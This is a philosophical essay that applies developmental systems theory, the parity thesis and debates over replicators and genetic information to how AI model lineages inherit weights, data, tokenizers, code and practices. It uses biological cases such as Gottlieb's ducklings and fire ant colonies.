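# Developmental systems theory and extended inheritance in AI model lineages

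## Developmental systems theory and how an AI model is made

Developmental systems theory is a view in the philosophy of biology about what organisms inherit and how they develop their typical form. On this view, many interacting resources rebuild an organism's life cycle in each generation, and no single resource contains the plan. These resources include genes, the chemistry of the egg cell, parental care and the habitat where the young grow up. Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, who did most to develop the theory, contrasted it with the common belief that genes carry the instructions for an organism while everything else supplies material or surroundings.

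A company releases an AI model and later a successor, which often resembles it in manner, abilities and faults. A series in which earlier models help cause and shape later ones is a model lineage. Many things may pass down a lineage, including data, code, hardware, the numbers inside the network and the habits of the people who build it. Little published work applies developmental systems theory to model lineages. The theory's founders wrote about animals and plants, and applying their concepts to AI is an extrapolation they did not make.

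### Genes as replicators

Undergraduate textbooks typically define evolution as change in gene frequency. Griffiths and Gray, in *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, trace the definition to a short argument. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, variations that affect fitness, and variants that offspring inherit. If offspring inherit only genes, then only genetic change can accumulate. The textbooks assume that offspring inherit only genes, and the argument depends on that assumption.

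In the 1960s and 1970s the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins went further and treated the gene as the unit that selection favours or eliminates. In this view, a gene's environment includes the other genes in the same body as well as temperature, food and predators, and how an embryo grows becomes a background matter.

Dawkins chose "replicator" as a broader term than "gene" and defined it in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three basic properties: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity applies to the sequence handed down through copies, because no physical stretch of DNA lasts long and a gene loses half its substance at each replication. Replicators produce organisms, or "vehicles", which help them multiply by dealing with the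 outside world. Dawkins argued that an organism cannot itself be a replicator because organisms break up too easily (sexual reproduction takes them apart every generation) and do not pass on changes in their own structure.

This way of thinking doesn't require DNA. Williams defined an evolutionary gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes on its own, so a computer file could in principle qualify. But copying requires machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the cell's copying apparatus to a photocopier, which people ignore because they are looking at the page, although the machine does all the copying. Describing willow seeds drifting past, Dawkins insisted in 1986 that it was raining programs, and that this would be no plainer if floppy disks were falling from the sky. An AI model really is stored on disks,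 but it is less clear whether what they hold amounts to a set of instructions for making the next model.

### From Lehrman to Griffiths and Gray

The opposing tradition predates the concept of the replicator. In 1922 the psychologist Zing Yang Kuo asked how we acquire our instincts, a question that treats instinct as something that itself needs explaining. Daniel Lehrman, a comparative psychologist, made the same criticism of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinctive behaviour in 1953. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, call Lehrman perhaps the most important single figure in the theory's development. He objected that labels such as "innate" hide the need to find out how a behaviour develops. He also objected to the usual compromise, that heredity and environment interact. It is the organism that interacts with its environment, he wrote, and the organism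 is different at each stage. A list of ingredients therefore leaves out an essential factor, the state of the organism when each ingredient arrived.

Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on mallard ducklings illustrate this. A mother mallard uses an assembly call to bring her brood out of the nest. Newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer it to the calls of other species, even if they were incubated in isolation and have never heard their mother. This preference depends on experience in the egg, though it looks like an instinct. *Developmental and dynamic systems* (Grossi, Duchesne and Maney, 2026) recounts that Gottlieb noticed ducklings start to vocalise before they hatch, and wondered whether hearing themselves mattered. When he prevented them from vocalising in the egg, the preference for the mother's call disappeared. When he also played a chicken's call to silenced ducklings before hatching,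 they hatched preferring the chicken's call.

The experiment undermines the inference from "nobody taught it" to "it was in the genes". Isolating the egg did not remove experience, because the duckling could still hear itself vocalise. This does not show that genes matter less than people thought, since they presumably have a good deal to do with why a duckling vocalises in the egg at all.

The biologist Conrad Waddington used the phrase "developmental system" in 1952 for all of an organism's genes and their products interacting as the organism grows. Oyama broadened the idea in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). She argued that what a gene, or any other single factor, means for the finished organism depends on its role in the larger system, so the information cannot already be in the gene before development. Biologists had long agreed that every trait depends on both genes and surroundings,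 but this had not changed their approach, because they could still say that the genes supplied the information and the surroundings merely supported it. Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, credit the theory's name to a 1992 book on developmental psychology by Donald Ford and Richard Lerner. In 1994, Griffiths and Gray applied the name to Oyama's critique and extended it to evolution, claiming that a lineage is a series of life cycles, each of which sets off the next.

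Griffiths and Gray redefine inheritance to cover any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps explain why each generation resembles the last. This claim is known as extended inheritance. A companion claim, the parity thesis, is that no principled division separates one kind of developmental resource from all the others.

Dawkins had already objected in 1982 that "genetic factors replicate themselves, blemishes and all, but non-genetic factors do not." Griffiths and Gray answer that many non-genetic variations also pass to the next generation and change its life cycle. They disagree partly because they use the word "inherit" for different purposes. Dawkins wanted to identify whatever can copy its own errors and so accumulate change under selection, while Griffiths and Gray wanted to explain resemblance between generations. Sunlight counts as inherited in their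 sense wherever development needs it, but not in his. The question of what an AI model inherits has the same ambiguity.

### How developers build a model

Developers build most large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, through roughly the same sequence of steps, but they vary the details and keep many of them private.

Developers begin by gathering web pages, books, computer code, material they license or pay people to write, and text that earlier models produced. They remove duplicates and junk and choose the data mixture, which is how much of each kind of text to use.

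A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, each typically a word or part of a word, and assigns each one a number. Developers usually build the tokenizer with a statistical procedure that joins strings of characters that often occur together, and they fix it before training starts. Everything that follows depends on this choice. Suppose token 5,012 stands for "river". If someone later paired the trained network with a tokenizer that assigned 5,012 to "invoice" and reshuffled the other numbers in the same way, the output would be gibberish, even though the numbers inside the network were unchanged.

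Then comes pretraining. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights, of which a large model has many billions. They start out random. A number called the seed fixes those starting values and the other random choices in the run, such as the order in which the data arrive. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program scores it on the tokens that really did:

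L(w) = −(1/T) Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here w stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. The loss, L, is the average surprise per token. A token that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss. It shifts all the weights a small step that way, then repeats the process with the next batch of text, often over trillions of tokens. No engineer chooses an individual weight. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but rather poor at following requests.

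Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as well-written answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs.

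The training recipe consists of the code, the settings, the data mixture and the order of the stages. It does not fully determine the weights, because running the same recipe with two different seeds produces two networks that differ in nearly every weight, even if they behave much alike.

Throughout the process, developers save copies of the weights at intervals and test them with exams, practical tasks and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They use the results to choose which copy to keep and which changes to the recipe to carry forward. Testing does not change the weights, but it shapes the lineage because developers seldom build on copies or changes that score badly.

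A company releases a model either by publishing the weights for download or by keeping them on its own servers and selling access. In a finished product, the company usually adds standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. As people use the model, its output spreads across the web and into code and company records, where developers look for data to train the next model. This creates a kind of loop, though the boundary between one model generation and the next is less clear than the loop suggests.

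### Three ways for one model to descend from another

The simplest way to make a new model is to copy an existing model's weights, fine-tune them for medical questions or a new language, and release the result. Dawkins's vocabulary fits this case well. The copy is exact, anyone with the file can make as many copies as they like, and every copy carries any flaws in the original. If every model lineage worked this way, there would be a strong case for calling the weights the genes of AI without further qualification.

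But developers also train successors from scratch. The new network starts from random numbers rather than the old weights, and it often has a different size or layout, so the two sets of weights don't correspond one to one. Developers still carry over much of the data, the training code, the tests, the chips, the staff's sense of what tends to work, and perhaps the tokenizer. The successor may therefore closely resemble its predecessor, which is hard to explain if heredity lies in the weights alone.

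A developer can also train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or it may train only on text the teacher wrote. It has its own weights and possibly its own architecture. Biology has no clear counterpart. Francis Crick's Central Dogma of 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, rules out any transfer of sequence information from protein back into DNA, and Dawkins excluded organisms from the replicators partly because they do not pass on changes in their structure. But in distillation, the teacher's behaviour, which is the closest thing a model has to a body and its habits, shapes the student's weights.

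Real models combine these routes. A company might pretrain a network from scratch on data partly generated by its predecessor, then fine-tune copies of it into a family of products. The question of which model is the "parent" can then have several correct answers.

### Where the resources come from

Griffiths and Gray sort developmental resources into four classes by origin. All four have rough equivalents in AI, though these equivalents are not part of the original scheme.

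Persistent resources exist regardless of what earlier generations did. Griffiths and Gray mention gravity, sunlight and the discarded shells that hermit crabs live in. For a language model, the equivalent is the stock of books that people wrote before language models existed. Collectively generated resources come from a whole population. Griffiths and Stotz give the example of cowbirds, which need the structure of a flock to develop normal behaviour, something no pair of parents can provide. In AI, web text written by many companies' models plays a similar part. Parental resources come from immediate ancestors, like breast milk or the mounds in which male brush turkeys incubate eggs. For a model, they include its predecessor's worked solutions, which developers collect to train it. Finally, some resources arise during development itself, such as the duckling's own calls, or the answers that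 a model produces in reinforcement learning and is then trained on.

The class of parental resources fits AI models worst. A brush turkey builds its own mound, but engineers build nearly everything that a new model needs. A tokenizer carried over from the last model comes from the company, and only in a loose sense from the parent model. If the company counts as part of the developmental system (the whole set of resources that rebuilds a lineage's typical features), the tokenizer is effectively a parental resource. But the company could also count as habitat. The biological scheme does not settle the choice, because in its standard examples the organisms that provide the resources are the same kind of creature as those that develop from them.

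The theory includes a resource in a developmental system if the features that a lineage stably reproduces require it in each generation, and leaves out the rest. Griffiths and Hochman explain this rule with vitamin C. Most mammals synthesise their own, so the vitamin C in their environment is not part of their developmental system. Primates lost this ability and depend on food for vitamin C, so it is part of theirs. By the same rule, a data source that developers could drop without changing any recurring trait of a model lineage would not count, however often they had reused it. Identifying such sources takes experiments.

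Persistent resources are also a problem for attempts to keep the concept of a replicator and extend it to more things, which is roughly what Kim Sterelny and colleagues proposed in 1996. Griffiths and Stotz object that a persistent resource does not multiply when the lineage using it succeeds. Only the lineage's relationship to the resource recurs, and calling a relationship a replicator makes the term too broad to be useful. An archive of old books is a fair parallel, because each generation of models trains on it again but the success of the line does not add to it.

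Unlike old books, a weights file is copied more often when its model succeeds, and the copies keep its errors. For AI, the theory raises the question of whether this difference makes the weights what a model inherits and the other resources merely the conditions under which it inherits them.

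## The argument that no inherited resource is privileged

People who call genes special usually have an experiment in mind. Raise two flies that differ in one gene under the same conditions, and the gene must account for any consistent difference between them. The parity argument accepts this reasoning and applies it to everything else:

1. A change in a gene, with everything else fixed, can change the organism.
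2. A change in many other resources, with the genes and everything else fixed, can also change the organism.
3. Many of those other resources recur in every generation, so differences in them can run down a lineage as genetic differences do.
4. So neither making a difference nor recurring puts genes in a class of their own.
5. No other test puts them there either.
6. Therefore no principled division separates genes from other inherited resources.

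Gottlieb's ducklings, which hatched preferring a chicken's call, are a good example of step 2. Step 5 is much harder to defend because it covers every test anyone might propose. In practice, supporters of parity respond to proposed tests one at a time, so the argument is more of an open challenge to find a test that works than a proof that none exists.

The philosopher Thomas Pradeu ranks the claims of developmental systems theory by how many biologists accept them, as Huneman (2013) reports in *Causal Parity and Externalisms*. Virtually all biologists agree that factors other than genes are important in development. Few agree that genes have no privileged role, and only a very small fraction would give up the division between nature and nurture.

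### The fire ants

Step 3 requires cases where a difference is passed down a lineage without a genetic difference causing it. Griffiths and Gray used the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* as an example. Some fire ant colonies have a single egg-laying queen and others have several, and each type tends to produce more colonies of the same type.

Keller and Ross (1993), in *Phenotypic plasticity and "cultural transmission" of alternative social organizations*, compared young winged queens from both types of colony. The queens hardly differed in weight or fat as pupae and newly emerged adults, but once mature, those from single-queen colonies were much heavier and fatter. Keller and Ross then raised queens in colonies of the other type and found that the type of colony in which a queen matured largely determined her build. A queen's build limits her options for reproducing, so each type of colony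 tends to produce queens that continue that type.

This looks like inheritance through upbringing, although Keller and Ross noted that variation at one genetic locus also seemed to play some part. Five years later, they found a much larger genetic role when they traced the two colony types to a single genomic element, marked by a gene called Gp-9 (Ross and Keller, *Genetic control of social organization in an ant*, 1998). They then converted colonies from one type to the other by changing the mix of genotypes among the workers (*Experimental conversion of colony social organization by manipulation of worker genotype composition*, 2001).

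Biologists now call the element the Sb supergene, a large region of chromosome 16 that is inherited as a block. Walker, Lacy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant* that single-queen colonies lack it, while in multi-queen colonies every reproducing queen carries one copy and most workers carry at least one. Workers with the supergene kill young adult queens that lack it. The two colony types therefore do differ genetically, so the example fails, although it was reasonable given the evidence in 1993.

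The cross-fostering result still stands. A queen's own genes were not the main reason she matured as she did. But the result does not rule out a large role for genes, because the genes of the workers in a foster colony shape part of a young queen's environment. This influence can also spread from worker to worker. Workers from single-queen colonies never carry Sb, but Walker and colleagues cite evidence that they will tolerate queens that carry it after exposure to relatively few workers that do.

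An experiment on the Alpine silver ant, which has its own separately evolved supergene, isolated the workers' part in this. De Gasperin, Blacher and colleagues (2025), in *Supergene regulation of ant social organization*, mated queens that had only the single-queen version with males that had the multi-queen version, so the workers carried the multi-queen version but their mother did not. Each queen founded a colony alone in the laboratory. The researchers later connected 146 pairs of colonies, including pairs with ordinary single-queen or multi-queen genotypes, and watched whether they merged. Workers that inherited the multi-queen version from their father were enough to make merging more likely, whatever their mother's genotype. Colonies with only the single-queen version never merged with each other or with colonies of the ordinary multi-queen genotype, though there were just 16 such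 pairs.

Step 3 does not depend on the fire ant example. Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, lists several well-documented cases of epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. The cases involve the symmetry of flowers, eye colour in fruit flies and a set of traits in mice. Although they are few compared with the whole of genetics, step 3 requires only that there be some.

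### What "parity" could mean

The argument's conclusion is vague. Stegmann thinks there is no single parity thesis, and he distinguishes seven readings, some of which nobody defends.

The weakest reading is that development needs both genetic and non-genetic causes. This is the consensus in biology, and the equivalent claim for AI is just as uncontroversial, since producing a model takes code and chips as well as data. The strongest reading, that genes and other factors contribute in exactly the same way, is plainly false. When a cell copies its DNA, the old strand determines the order of the new bases, while the enzyme DNA polymerase joins them together. Griffiths and Robin Knight dismissed this strongest reading as a "strawman" in 1998.

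A more philosophical version of the argument goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought it arbitrary to call one factor "the" cause and the rest mere conditions. On this view, the template and the enzyme do different jobs, but both are causes, and no deeper category sets the template apart. Marcel Weber objected that the truth of parity then depends on a general theory of causation, so it is no longer a claim about biology and would hold equally for spark plugs and petrol.

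Kenneth Waters attacked the Millean version more directly. The RNA molecules in a bacterium at any one moment differ in sequence, and so do the DNA templates that produced them, but the bacterium has only one sort of RNA polymerase. The templates are therefore what Waters calls the actual difference makers, and he argues that this is a real distinction among causes. Stegmann accepts that such a distinction may exist but denies that biologists mean this when they say that DNA determines a sequence. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put synthetic RNA made only of uracil into a cell-free mixture and got a protein chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. They concluded that the RNA was acting as a template, even though neither template nor product varied. In other trials they kept the template the same and varied the amino acid, which made the amino acid the difference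 maker, but they still concluded that the RNA was the template.

Waters's test is easy to apply to AI models, and the result depends on which models one compares. If a company fine-tunes ten copies of one base model on ten datasets, the data are the actual difference maker, but if it fine-tunes ten different base models on one dataset, the base models' weights are the actual difference maker.

Lisa Gannett extended Mill's idea, arguing that scientists pick out causes on the basis of practical interests alone. Stegmann finds this implausible. Which base joins the growing strand depends on the base opposite, and the polymerase will join whichever fits. The rules of base pairing matter too, but they are the same for every base, so biologists leave them in the background and pick the factor that varies and explains why one base joins rather than another. The same reasoning can apply to training.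 The program that adjusts the weights does the same arithmetic on any text, so the data mixture is the first place to look for why a model writes better Portuguese than Finnish.

Griffiths and his co-authors instead defend what Stegmann calls the no-dichotomies view. It denies that development involves two kinds of factor that differ in several major ways at once, with genes alone carrying information, replicating and controlling development while everything else serves as their material. (Whether weights or training recipes carry information in the relevant sense is a separate question.) Control comes in several kinds. The fruit-fly gene *eyeless* sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes that build an eye, but temperature has an equally dramatic effect on turtles, where it determines sex. Stegmann suspects that another kind of control is more exclusive to templates. In an early automatic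 loom, each step in the weaving depended on a punched card rather than on the steps before it, and he thinks DNA templates work like the cards. Training data work differently, because the effect of a batch of text depends on how earlier batches changed the weights.

The last reading is that for every role a gene plays, some non-genetic factor plays it too, and for every role a non-genetic factor plays, some gene plays it too. The second claim is wrong, because some chemical reactions that development requires depend on molecules other than DNA or RNA. The first is doubtful, because Weber listed 18 roles of DNA and suggested that a few might be unique to it. Stegmann thinks the evidence is good that at least the combination of roles is unique.

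So the trivial reading is true, and Mill's reading is a respectable position in metaphysics, but biologists learn little from it. The no-dichotomies view is the best of the substantive readings, provided it claims only that the features people associate with genes can occur separately and that other resources have some of them. That claim is weaker than step 6. A unique combination of roles might well count as a principled division, though a supporter of parity could answer that anything has a unique combination if the list of roles is long enough.

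### Keeping a privileged class but widening it

Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison accepted much of the evidence for parity but rejected its conclusion. *The Extended Replicator* (1996) keeps a privileged class of replicators and includes in it anything that selection has favoured for making offspring resemble their parents. They called such things "devices with developmental biofunctions" (quoted by Stegmann), where a thing's biofunction is the effect for which selection has preserved it. Genes qualify, and so on a broad definition do the songs that young birds learn from their parents and the microbes that some animals pass to their young. Gravity does not, because it is not a result of selection. If this argument works, step 5 is false, because a history of selection separates genes and the other replicators from everything else.

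In 1997 Griffiths and Gray replied that a class this wide includes everything except persistent resources such as sunlight, and that persistent resources can determine which lineages succeed. For example, cuckoos and some parasitic insects imprint on the host species they grow up with and seek it out as adults. Griffiths and Stotz explain that two populations could have exactly the same imprinting mechanism and still differ in fitness because they have attached themselves to different hosts. The mechanism is a replicator in the extended sense, but it is the same in both populations, so the difference in fitness comes from the hosts, which aren't replicators.

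This reply works well against the claim that replicators explain everything. It is less effective against the claim that they form a real class, because the class still has a boundary even if it excludes only persistent resources. Weber, by contrast, objects that the widened class is too broad, since it lumps together things as different as learned song and copied DNA. He reserves the term "hereditary replication" for copying in which a change to the copied factor passes to later generations and affects the traits that factor helps to produce. Most non-genetic candidates, such as chemical gradients in the egg, fail this stricter test, though some epigenetic marks pass it.

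### The tests applied to AI models

None of these philosophers was writing about AI. The table below applies their two main tests to the resources developers carry from one model to the next. The first column of answers covers whether changing only that resource would change the new model. The second covers whether developers keep the resource because it makes new models resemble earlier ones, which is the closest equivalent of the extended replicator. The answers are inferences from how developers build models, not experimental results.

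| Resource | Does changing it alone change the new model? | Do developers keep it for making new models turn out like earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the new model starts from them | Yes, when they build on a copy |
| Data | Yes | Yes for sets they curate, no for old books |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Partly, but often just for compatibility |
| Code | Yes, if it changes how training works | Largely |
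| Hardware | A little through rounding, and a lot if it limits the model's size | No |
| Working practice | Yes, through the choices that staff make | Sometimes |

In model lineages, making a difference does not single out any resource, as the parity argument predicts. The selection test does better, but it has to be adapted. Sterelny and his colleagues had natural selection in mind, whereas here engineers choose what to keep. They generally want the next model to be better than the last, not the same. Still, a company whose customers rely on a model's manner or the format of its answers has reason to keep whatever produces them. A resource can also recur for reasons unrelated to its effect on the model. For example, a company might keep an old tokenizer for years only because replacing it would mean reworking everything built around it.

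If the test applies anyway, the privileged class includes the weights, the curated data, most of the code and some of the staff's habits, but not the chips or the old books. Griffiths and Gray's complaint about biology then applies to AI almost unchanged. A class that includes both the weights and the data-cleaning team's habits does not help anyone who wants to treat the weights as the genes of AI.

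### The argument from exact copying

A better argument for privileging the weights is that they are copied exactly, while cells make occasional errors in copying DNA. The weights also pass Weber's stricter test. If someone alters them so that the model is ruder, every later copy will be ruder too, and so will many of the models that developers fine-tune from those copies, probably.

But the tokenizer, the training code and the data are also files. They can be copied as exactly as the weights, and an error in any of them can pass to every model that developers later train with it. Exact copying therefore doesn't distinguish weights from other files, though it does distinguish files from chips and habits.

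A defender can add that the weights do far more on their own than the data. Anyone who has the weights, the tokenizer and some fairly standard code to run them has practically the whole model, while someone with only the data does not. That difference is real, but it makes the weights less like genes, because genes are present at the start of development and trained weights are its result. Dawkins's reasons for denying that organisms are replicators don't apply to a weights file, which doesn't break up and whose copies include everything that training has changed. Fine-tuning a copy is more like duplicating an adult and teaching the duplicate something new than like having a child.

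Successors trained from scratch are a bigger problem for the view that weights are privileged, because they can resemble their predecessors without receiving any weights from them. One response is to count only models built from copied weights as descendants, but this makes weights privileged by definition and doesn't explain the resemblance.

A more interesting response is that the old weights can act indirectly. If the previous model wrote some of the training text or graded the new model's answers, its weights helped to shape the new model even though no weights were copied. The fire ants are a fair parallel, since the workers' genes affect how a young queen matures without entering her body. The same kind of indirect influence calls for caution in interpreting AI experiments that resemble cross-fostering. If a fresh network trained on another company's data picks up that company's style,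 this does not show that weights played no part, because the company's older models may have written some of the data.

This response keeps the old weights among the causes. But the new network receives only text or scores, from which nobody could normally reconstruct those weights. If the developers used none of the old model's outputs, its weights can influence the new model only through people who saw how the old one behaved and adjusted the training recipe.

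An inherited resource might also be privileged because it is transmitted for longer. Francesca Merlin argued, in a passage that Huneman quotes, that factors transmitted over many generations matter more as causes of evolution than factors transmitted over only one. In biology this favours genes over epigenetic marks, which can fade. In a line of models trained from scratch, it would count against the weights, since each set lasts for a single model generation while the code, the tokenizer and the staff's habits may last for several.

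### Whether the privileged resource depends on the way of descent

Which inherited resource has the best claim to being privileged depends on how one model descends from another. For fine-tuned copies, it is the weights. For models trained from scratch, it is some part of the recipe and the data. For distilled models, it is the teacher's output, possibly along with any weights the student started with.

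Parity requires that no resource be privileged within a single way of descent. If each way of descent has its own privileged resource, there are several kinds of replicator, much as Sterelny and his colleagues would expect, and parity is not yet established. Among fine-tuned copies, the weights are privileged because they are the only resource that arrives with most of the model's abilities already in place, and a short round of fine-tuning usually changes only some of those abilities. Among models trained from scratch, no resource is privileged in this way. The data, the code and the tokenizer are all copied exactly and all affect the result, and only experiments can settle how finely each controls it. The no-dichotomies view is plausible for these models but rather implausible for fine-tuned copies.

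Persistent resources are the one case that a plurality of replicators can't account for. Suppose two companies have the same code, tokenizer and working habits, but only one has access to a large archive of old newspapers. That company's models might know more about the nineteenth century, generation after generation. The archive explains this lasting difference, although it isn't a replicator even in the extended sense. A supporter of replicators could say that the company's access, rather than the archive itself, is renewed and selected, but access is a relationship, so the objection to counting relationships as replicators applies to it.

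## Whether weights or training recipes encode a model

The case for parity is about causes, so it does not refute the argument that genes are special because only they contain instructions. Engineers make a similar claim about AI when they say that a model is just its weights, or that anyone with the recipe has the model.

### Blueprints, programs and cakes

Konrad Lorenz gave a classic version of the argument in a 1965 book answering Lehrman's criticisms. He granted that a young stickleback needs oxygen, food and light to develop, but argued that none of these could supply the information that a rival male has a red belly. He concluded that this information came from the species' past and that the genome held it like a blueprint.

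This is a good argument about how sticklebacks came to fit their world, but it doesn't explain how any one fish develops its response to red. The psychologists Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry later called this kind of confusion the phylogeny fallacy, which Griffiths and Hochman explain as answering a question about how a trait develops with an account of why it evolved. Lehrman agreed that selection favours genomes that lead to well-adapted animals in a normal environment. But he wrote in 1970 that the path from egg to adult is "devious" and sometimes includes experience.

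A blueprint is a poor metaphor for the genome. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that parts of DNA don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the finished object. A blueprint also shows what to build but not how to build it. And it leaves little room for variation, yet genetically identical animals turn out differently even in almost identical surroundings.

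In 1961 Ernst Mayr and, separately, François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the idea of a genetic program. A program at least has steps, as development does. But Mitchell and Cheney distinguish the steps visible in an embryo from the coded steps in the genome that supposedly explain them. Biologists have observed only the steps in the embryo. A recipe is a slightly better analogy for development, because it can leave out the chemistry of baking and a cook who follows it never bakes exactly the same cake twice.

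No line of the training code corresponds to a model's knowledge of French or its habit of apologising, so the code is not a blueprint for such traits, just as a genome is not a blueprint for an organism. The metaphors of program and recipe may still seem safer in AI than in biology, because AI developers write real programs and use "recipe" as a technical term.

### Swapping the source and the channel

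Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication gives "information" an exact meaning. If X and Y are the states of two things, the information that each carries about the other, in bits, is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Suppose a developer picks one of four datasets at random, keeps everything else the same, and can always tell from the finished model which dataset was used. The dataset then carries two bits of information about the model. If the developer instead fixes the dataset and picks one of four tokenizers in the same way, the tokenizer carries the two bits. The dataset is now part of the channel, meaning the background conditions that connect a signal's source to its receiver.

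Griffiths and Hochman make the same point with a car. A driver treats turning the key as the signal and the ignition coil as part of the channel, but a mechanic testing the coil treats it as the source. Maynard Smith conceded the point for organisms in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000). A gene for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, carries information about adult limbs, but a baby's poor diet carries information about its growth in the same way.

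Choosing a standard environment and saying that genes code for whatever they produce there does not show that genes, rather than the environment, code for the organism. Most acorns rot or are eaten, so if "standard" means "usual", an acorn's genes code for a rotten acorn. If it means "the conditions in which oaks grow", whoever picked those conditions had already decided that the genes code for an oak. One could just as well choose a standard acorn and say that the soil codes for the tree. Training recipes have the same problem, because developers try out many recipes on small test models that they then discard, so the usual product of a recipe may well be a discarded test model.

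Oyama argued that information itself has a developmental history. Griffiths and Hochman describe a fitting case in rats. A mother rat licks her male pups more than her female pups, and the males need this licking to develop normally. She is responding to a difference in the pups' urine that exists only because of earlier sexual development, so the signal that guides the later stage isn't there at the start. Similarly, in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, which don't exist before the run begins.

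### Selected signals and inherited representations

Maynard Smith accepted that Shannon's measure doesn't single out genes, but he thought biologists meant something stronger by information. A person who speaks codes a meaning into sounds, and in biology, he wrote, "the coder is natural selection", because past selection kept a DNA sequence because of its effects. He also argued that genes are symbols, since the triplet CAC stands for the amino acid histidine but no chemical reason prevents it from standing for glycine.

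Griffiths, in *Genetic Information*, objected that Maynard Smith's concept applies equally to many non-genetic factors. For example, selection also shaped the chemical gradients in the egg that help establish the front and back of the body. According to *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, this criticism misses Maynard Smith's purpose, which was to describe what stays constant across generations rather than how an embryo develops. That defence is fair, but it makes his claim much less useful for arguing that the genome contains a plan for development.

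Shea (2011), in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, set a stricter test. A signal represents something only if it has a consumer, a system whose function is to respond to different signals with different outputs. Each embryo has only one genome, so this consumer is visible only over evolutionary time. Shea thinks development qualifies because selection seems to have improved the DNA system for passing on traits in general. Cells proofread copied DNA, and the genetic code pairs triplets with amino acids so that common copying errors are less harmful.

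On this account, a gene has two kinds of content. Shea's example in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* is a female hummingbird whose long, curved bill fits the flowers she feeds from. Her genes instruct development to produce that bill, and they indicate that flowers of a matching shape are likely to be in her environment. The instruction goes unfulfilled if development goes wrong, and the indication is false if the flowers have disappeared.

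Shea's test, like Weber's test for hereditary replication, excludes the egg's gradients. In fruit flies, if an experimenter alters the proteins a mother puts in an egg, the offspring may change, but the change stops with that generation because the proteins the offspring puts in her own eggs depend on her genes. Shea's test also excludes hermit crabs' shells, but it probably admits some chemical marks on DNA. It perhaps admits human imitation too, since children over about three copy even the pointless steps of a task, while chimpanzees skip them. Some non-genetic resources therefore have the same special role as genes, but most do not. Shea offered this to developmental systems theorists as a friendly amendment, although he expected Oyama to reject any talk of genetic information.

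### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney borrow their alternative from machine learning. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that passes its input, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The middle layer can't hold every detail, so the network learns a compact description of what horses have in common. Sampling from that description produces pictures of new horses. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the compact description, and development unpacks it. Many genes jointly constrain how cells organise themselves, so the genome doesn't list body parts.

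They find the "resource" of developmental systems theory "decidedly vague", but concede that one could treat the genome and the fertilised egg together as the generative model. They insist only that the genome has a distinctive role, a modest claim that is compatible with the no-dichotomies version of parity.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) takes up the idea and places the generative model in the genome together with the mechanisms of gene regulation and development, much as the concession allows. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) has the opposite emphasis, though it isn't a reply to Mitchell and Cheney. Muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to suit whatever bones are present, so a longer limb doesn't need matching changes throughout a genetic blueprint. On that view, development is more interaction than decoding. Mitchell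 and Cheney could accept nearly all of this, since they too attribute most of development to self-organising cells. The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether "decoding" is a good word for the process.

Mitchell and Cheney also note that an organism inherits a compressed description, whereas a new machine-learning model starts from random weights. This is true of models trained from scratch, but fine-tuned copies start from weights that have already been trained.

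### Weights and behaviour

The claim that weights encode a model's behaviour is easier to defend than the claims about recipes and data. Engineers write inference code, the software that runs a finished model, to work with any weights file of the right layout. This code is close to what Shea calls a consumer, except that it is a product of design rather than natural selection, and researchers can immediately see how it responds to different files. The weights are also arbitrary, like Maynard Smith's symbols, because the effect of a number depends on its place in the file and on the code that uses it.

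The surrounding conditions matter a great deal, though. Developers train a chat model on text with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Without those markers, the same weights may produce rambling text or generate the user's next question. This resembles the acorn problem, but it has a better answer here because the developers chose a particular format as the standard environment and trained the weights for it.

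The source and channel of information can still swap. If the weights stay fixed and the standing instructions vary, the instructions carry the information about how the model will behave. Shea's treatment of flexible traits helps with this. A gene that selection favoured for its flexibility has conditional content, an instruction to develop one form in one environment and a different form in another. Similarly, weights encode a range of behaviours that depend on the prompt, rather than one fixed character.

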